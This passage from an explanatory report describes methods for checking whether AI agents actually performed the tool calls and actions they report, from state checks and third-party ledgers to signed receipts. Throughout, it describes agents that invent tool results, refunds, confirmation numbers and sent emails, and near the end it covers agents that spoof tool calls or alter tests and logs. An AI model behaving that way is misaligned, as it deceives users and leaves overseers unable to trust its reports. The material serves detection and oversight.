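The reviewer has to draw the sample from the results the agent claims, because the harness's list of calls won't include a result the agent invented without making a call. The formula also holds only if a re-run always exposes a false result. If a re-run exposes a false result only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of five falls to 23% with a 10% sample and 56% with a 30% sample.

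Spot checks are unlikely to catch a single fabrication in one session, but they can reveal that an agent fabricates regularly. If an agent makes up one result in each of 20 sessions, a 10% sample of all results has an 88% chance of catching at least one. For an individual session, it makes more sense to re-run the commands behind the most important claims, such as the final test result, and sample from the rest.

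### Comparing the final state with the expected one

Benchmark designers turned to state checks because agents can complete the same task in many ways. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, a benchmark from Apple, define milestones that must occur during a session. In one task, a user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The program looks for four milestones:

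- the cellular setting in the database changes to on
- the agent looks up the contact with the right arguments
- after both of these, the agent calls the tool that sends the message
- the message database then contains a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text

An agent that only reports sending the message can't reach the last milestone. Lu and colleagues also define "minefields", events that must not occur. If one does, the whole session scores zero. In one task, GPT-4 needed the current time but had no tool to get it. It made up a timestamp and passed it to a tool that calculates time differences. That call was a minefield. A comparison of the final databases would have missed it, because the calculation didn't change them.

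Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, score customer-service agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The score is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. In one task, the customer returns a water bottle and wants to know how much money two options would save. The database must show that return and no other change, and the messages must contain both amounts. An agent that announces the return without making it scores zero.

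An agent can pass without doing everything properly. As Yao and colleagues point out, it could have made the return without first asking the customer to confirm, which the shop's policy requires.

AppWorld, another 2024 benchmark, has agents work across simulated apps. According to *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), different solutions can pass its tests of the final state, which also detect unwanted changes elsewhere.

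#### Current successors

Newer benchmarks still use the τ-bench design. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), the simulated customer can use tools too, so the customer and the agent can both change the same environment. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) adds a bank whose rules the agent has to find in 698 documents, and each task has a target state for the bank's database. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which uses this bank to study agents' memory, notes that grading is fully deterministic for all but one of the 97 tasks and needs no model as judge.

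Li and colleagues built Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks in areas such as retail, insurance and staff support. A program compares the state before and after the session to find the side effects, then applies a set of pass-or-fail checks. The agent must pass every check, so a missing refund fails the task, and so does a correct refund accompanied by a change to another customer's order. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of single attempts. Many failed attempts had ended cleanly after valid calls that changed the database, so neither the calls nor the final message would have revealed the failure.

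*STAGE-Claw* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tasks involving calendars, notes, reminders and email. In 95.4% of the runs that failed, at least one write to a real tool was missing, incomplete or in the wrong place, often after plausible intermediate output. These figures measure failures rather than fabrications, because an agent that didn't update the calendar may have admitted it.

The timing of a state check matters too. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents repair live applications. After the agent stops, a program measures speed and errors for three minutes while new traffic arrives. Depending on the task, it also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again. Some repairs worked when the agent declared success but failed afterwards, so a single check at that moment would have passed them. Fu and colleagues also report that their checks rejected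 claims of repairs that had never happened.

#### The cost of knowing the right state

A state check needs a correct description of what should have changed, and writing that description can take more work than making the comparison. Yao and colleagues ran each of their retail tasks more than 40 times to find instructions that allowed more than one outcome. Gurram audited the stored solutions to 945 tasks and found that 360 contradicted the user's question, for instance by naming a different product. A check against those solutions would have marked agents as failing when they did exactly what the user asked.

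Outside a benchmark, nobody has written down the correct final state, but the agent's own claim often includes enough of it to check. If the agent reports moving a meeting to Thursday at 3 p.m., the reviewer can open the calendar. Confirming that nothing else changed is harder because it requires a copy of the earlier state or a log of all changes.

State checks also don't show whether the agent made a change. A colleague may have moved the meeting, or it may already have been at 3 p.m. Fu and colleagues rule out the second possibility by running each task with an agent that does nothing and confirming that it fails. Reviewers of ordinary work can rule it out by recording the relevant state before the agent starts.

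### Traces with a third party

A real action often leaves a record with somebody other than the agent or its user. For example, an email arrives at another mail provider, and a payment appears in a payment company's ledger. Such records would help in two examples from *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour. In one, an email tool reports a failure, but the agent tells the user that the email went out. Checking the recipient's mailbox would expose the false claim. In the other, the agent reports submitting an order that is still a draft, which would be missing from the seller's list of orders.

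The main difficulty with these checks is getting access to the records. A company can usually look up its own payments, but it can't open a customer's mailbox, so it may have to ask the customer or rely on the mail provider's delivery record. Delays can also make a real action look invented, since a refund may take days to reach a bank statement.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the services themselves provide the evidence. Most monitoring tools collect their logs from the agent's own software or its operator's systems, so a fault or a dishonest operator can falsify the log along with the report. In Figuera's protocol, called Sello, the record comes from the service that received the call:

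1. The service carries out or refuses the request and writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, whether it succeeded, and short codes calculated from the input and output.
2. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it.
3. It adds a digital signature, which only the holder of the service's secret key can produce and anyone can verify with the matching public key.
4. It publishes the receipt in a public log that accepts additions but reveals any later alteration.
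5. The owner searches the log for receipts from the agent's calls, verifies them and compares them with the agent's report.

On a laptop, Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one, not counting the time to send it over the network. Each receipt is 467 bytes. Figuera gives no measured detection rate.

The protocol can't detect a false receipt signed by a service that colludes with the operator. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, so an empty log doesn't show that the agent did nothing. This matters less for fabricated actions, because an owner can require a receipt for every action the agent claims. But a missing receipt isn't quite proof of fabrication either, since the owner can verify the receipts the log returns but not that the log has returned all of them. The largest obstacle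 is that services have little reason to issue these receipts, and Figuera puts their current adoption at zero.

### Records from the harness or the tool

The harness can issue receipts without cooperation from outside services. In Basu's system, NabaOS, the harness runs each tool call and stores a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and the main facts in the output. It also calculates a code from the receipt's contents and a secret key. The language model has no access to the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never ran.

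The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. It must label each claim in its answer as direct tool output, an inference or something else, and name the supporting receipt. A program then looks up the receipt and compares it with the claim, so "Alice sent you five emails" fails if the receipt records three.

Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated answers in four languages. Two-thirds of the answers contained a planted falsehood. The table compares the detection rates with those of a simpler method, in which the model answers twice and a program flags claims that differ.

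| Planted falsehood | Receipts | Answering twice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 38% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% | 35% |
| Wrong fact from a real result | 89.1% | 41% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% | 52% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% | 55% |
| Source the agent never opened | 78.4% | 48% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of sound answers and about 12 milliseconds added per answer. The overall rate looks slightly high, because the six kinds of falsehood were equally common and their detection rates average 87%.

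Looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail, so the missed 5.8% of invented calls probably reflects difficulty matching a sentence to the call it refers to. Models followed the labelling instructions in only 85% to 92% of cases, and the program treated the remaining answers as unsupported. The planted falsehoods may also be easier to find than natural ones.

A valid receipt doesn't help if the tool's output was wrong or incomplete. The agent that added up half a revenue table would have had a genuine receipt for those rows. Re-running the call might catch the error if the second call returned the whole table.

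#### What a record covers

Some systems record much more than individual calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) links an agent's prompts, model responses, tool runs and decisions, and the data that went into them, in one graph. In its example, an agent chooses settings layer by layer for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and each choice affects the next. If a decision is surprising, a user can follow the graph back to the sensor readings behind it and forward to the layers that the decision influenced.

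A graph like this could help detect fabrications because an invented measurement leads back only to a model's response, not to a sensor or a tool run. Souza and colleagues demonstrate the graph with example queries on an imitation of the printing process. They don't report a detection rate or how much the recording slows the work.

*CATP* (2026) describes signed receipts that cover only the decision to allow an action, which its software records before the action runs. Such a receipt can show that an agent had permission to send a payment, but not that the payment went through. It also can't prove that the computer that issued it was trustworthy or ran the steps in the stated order.

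A genuine receipt can also end up next to the wrong claim. *Actions with Receipts* ties the exact words of a claim to its evidence and the recorded execution, so verification fails if someone moves the receipt to another claim.

For agents that operate a screen, screenshots can serve as the record of what happened. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a checker that gives screenshots precedence whenever they conflict with the agent's claims.

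### A refund with a plausible confirmation number

Suppose a shop's support agent tells a customer, "I've refunded $48.20 to your card. Your confirmation number is RF-7730419." The number has the same format as the shop's real ones, but the agent never called the refund tool.

The reviewer shouldn't test this by running the refund again. If the first refund was invented, the second call would pay the customer and create a real refund that someone could mistake for the first. If the first was genuine, the customer might get the money twice. The reviewer can safely look up the confirmation number instead, and here the shop's system has no record of it.

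The lookup works because only the refund system can create a valid number. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes test scenarios with the same safeguard, in which the second step of a task accepts only the identifier the first step created. A reviewer should still compare the order, amount and date, because the agent could have repeated a real number from another customer's refund.

For the state check, the reviewer opens the order, which should show a refund of $48.20 and no other change. It shows no refund. This check could give the wrong result if the agent had changed the order's status to "refunded" without sending any money, because the shop's database would then match the agent's claim even though the customer hadn't received the refund.

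The payment company's ledger covers that case. It lists no refund for this order, so no money has moved. The customer's bank statement would be a weaker test on the same day, since a genuine refund might not have appeared on it yet.

Finally, the reviewer finds no refund call or receipt in the harness's record. This shows that the agent made up the refund. With the ledger alone, the reviewer couldn't rule out that the agent had called the tool and misreported an error. The lookup is probably the easiest of these checks, and the ledger is the most reliable way to tell whether the customer still needs the money.

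### What different actions leave behind

The best check depends on the type of action. The third column of the table gives the check that takes the least effort and would normally show whether the action took place or the result is right.

| Action | Trace of a genuine action | Cheapest decisive check | What can stay undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only query | Usually no change to the data, perhaps an entry in the service's access log | Repeat the query if the data are fixed, otherwise compare the claim with a response saved by the harness | Invented values for changing data when nobody saved the response |
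| Local write | A new or changed file | Open the file and compare it with an earlier copy | Invented contents in a real file |
| Remote write | A changed record in another system | Look up the record directly in that system | Who made the change, or a later reversal |
| Message to a person | A copy with the recipient and a delivery record | Ask the recipient or check the delivery record | Whether the person read or understood it |
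| Long computation | Output files, a job record and a charge for computer time | Match the output to the job record and recompute one part | Errors in the parts nobody recomputed |

If an agent invented a test report and saved it as a file, a check that the file was written would pass, so the reviewer would still have to run the tests. For a long computation, the job record shows that something ran, and recalculating part of the output tests whether the job produced the reported result.

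### Read-only queries about changing data

Queries are hardest to check afterwards when the data they return keeps changing. Suppose an agent reports that a flight had seven seats left at 2 p.m., and a reviewer looks at 4 p.m. and finds three. The reviewer can't tell from the later count alone whether the airline sold four seats in between or the agent made up its number.

A mismatch with a later seat count gives the reviewer little evidence of fabrication if genuine counts change often. Suppose a genuine count has an 80% chance of changing within two hours, and an invented count has a 90% chance of differing from the later one. A mismatch is then only 1.125 times as likely after a fabrication as after a genuine query (0.9 ÷ 0.8). If genuine counts changed only 1% of the time, a mismatch would be 90 times as likely after a fabrication.

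The other checks don't help much. Looking up seats doesn't change the airline's database, so there is no new state to inspect. The airline may have logged the request, but a traveller normally can't see that log, and it may not include the answer. An emulator would have had to guess the seat count because it had no access to the airline's database, and by 4 p.m. the reviewer can no longer check what the database showed at 2 p.m.

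If the harness saved the tool's response with a timestamp, the reviewer can compare it with the agent's claim. Some sources also keep a history. For example, a weather service can report yesterday's temperature in Seattle, and a stock exchange can supply an earlier closing price.

Benchmarks mostly avoid the problem by asking questions with fixed answers. *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark for web agents in several languages, compares the agent's answer with an expected value for tasks that find information, and inspects database records for tasks that change something. Gurram excluded 25 tasks with relative dates such as "tomorrow", because the program couldn't determine the right call from the question alone. Their results are therefore little evidence of how well anyone could check live prices or seat counts.

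### Actions that nobody can repeat and records an agent can alter

Some actions, such as sending a message, deleting the only copy of a file or making a payment, can't be undone or safely repeated. A test can run them on a copy of the system instead. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) describes an environment in which agents can't reverse their changes. After the session, a separate evaluator compares the final database with one produced by replaying the correct actions. Companies can do this for systems they can copy, but not for a customer's inbox or another company's ledger.

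State checks and receipts also lose their value if the agent can change the evidence. A coding agent may have permission to edit the tests that a reviewer later runs, or the folder where the harness saves its logs. METR found spoofed tool calls in the transcripts of OpenAI's agents, so this concern is more than theoretical. A signature helps only if the agent can't access the key, and it shows that the record hasn't changed since signing, not that it was correct when signed.

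The usual protection is to prevent the agent from tampering with the evidence or the checker. In *Incident-Arena*, agents can read the system's measurements but not change them, and they have no access to the grading program or its data. A user can do something similar by checking a refund on the payment company's website instead of asking the agent that handled it.
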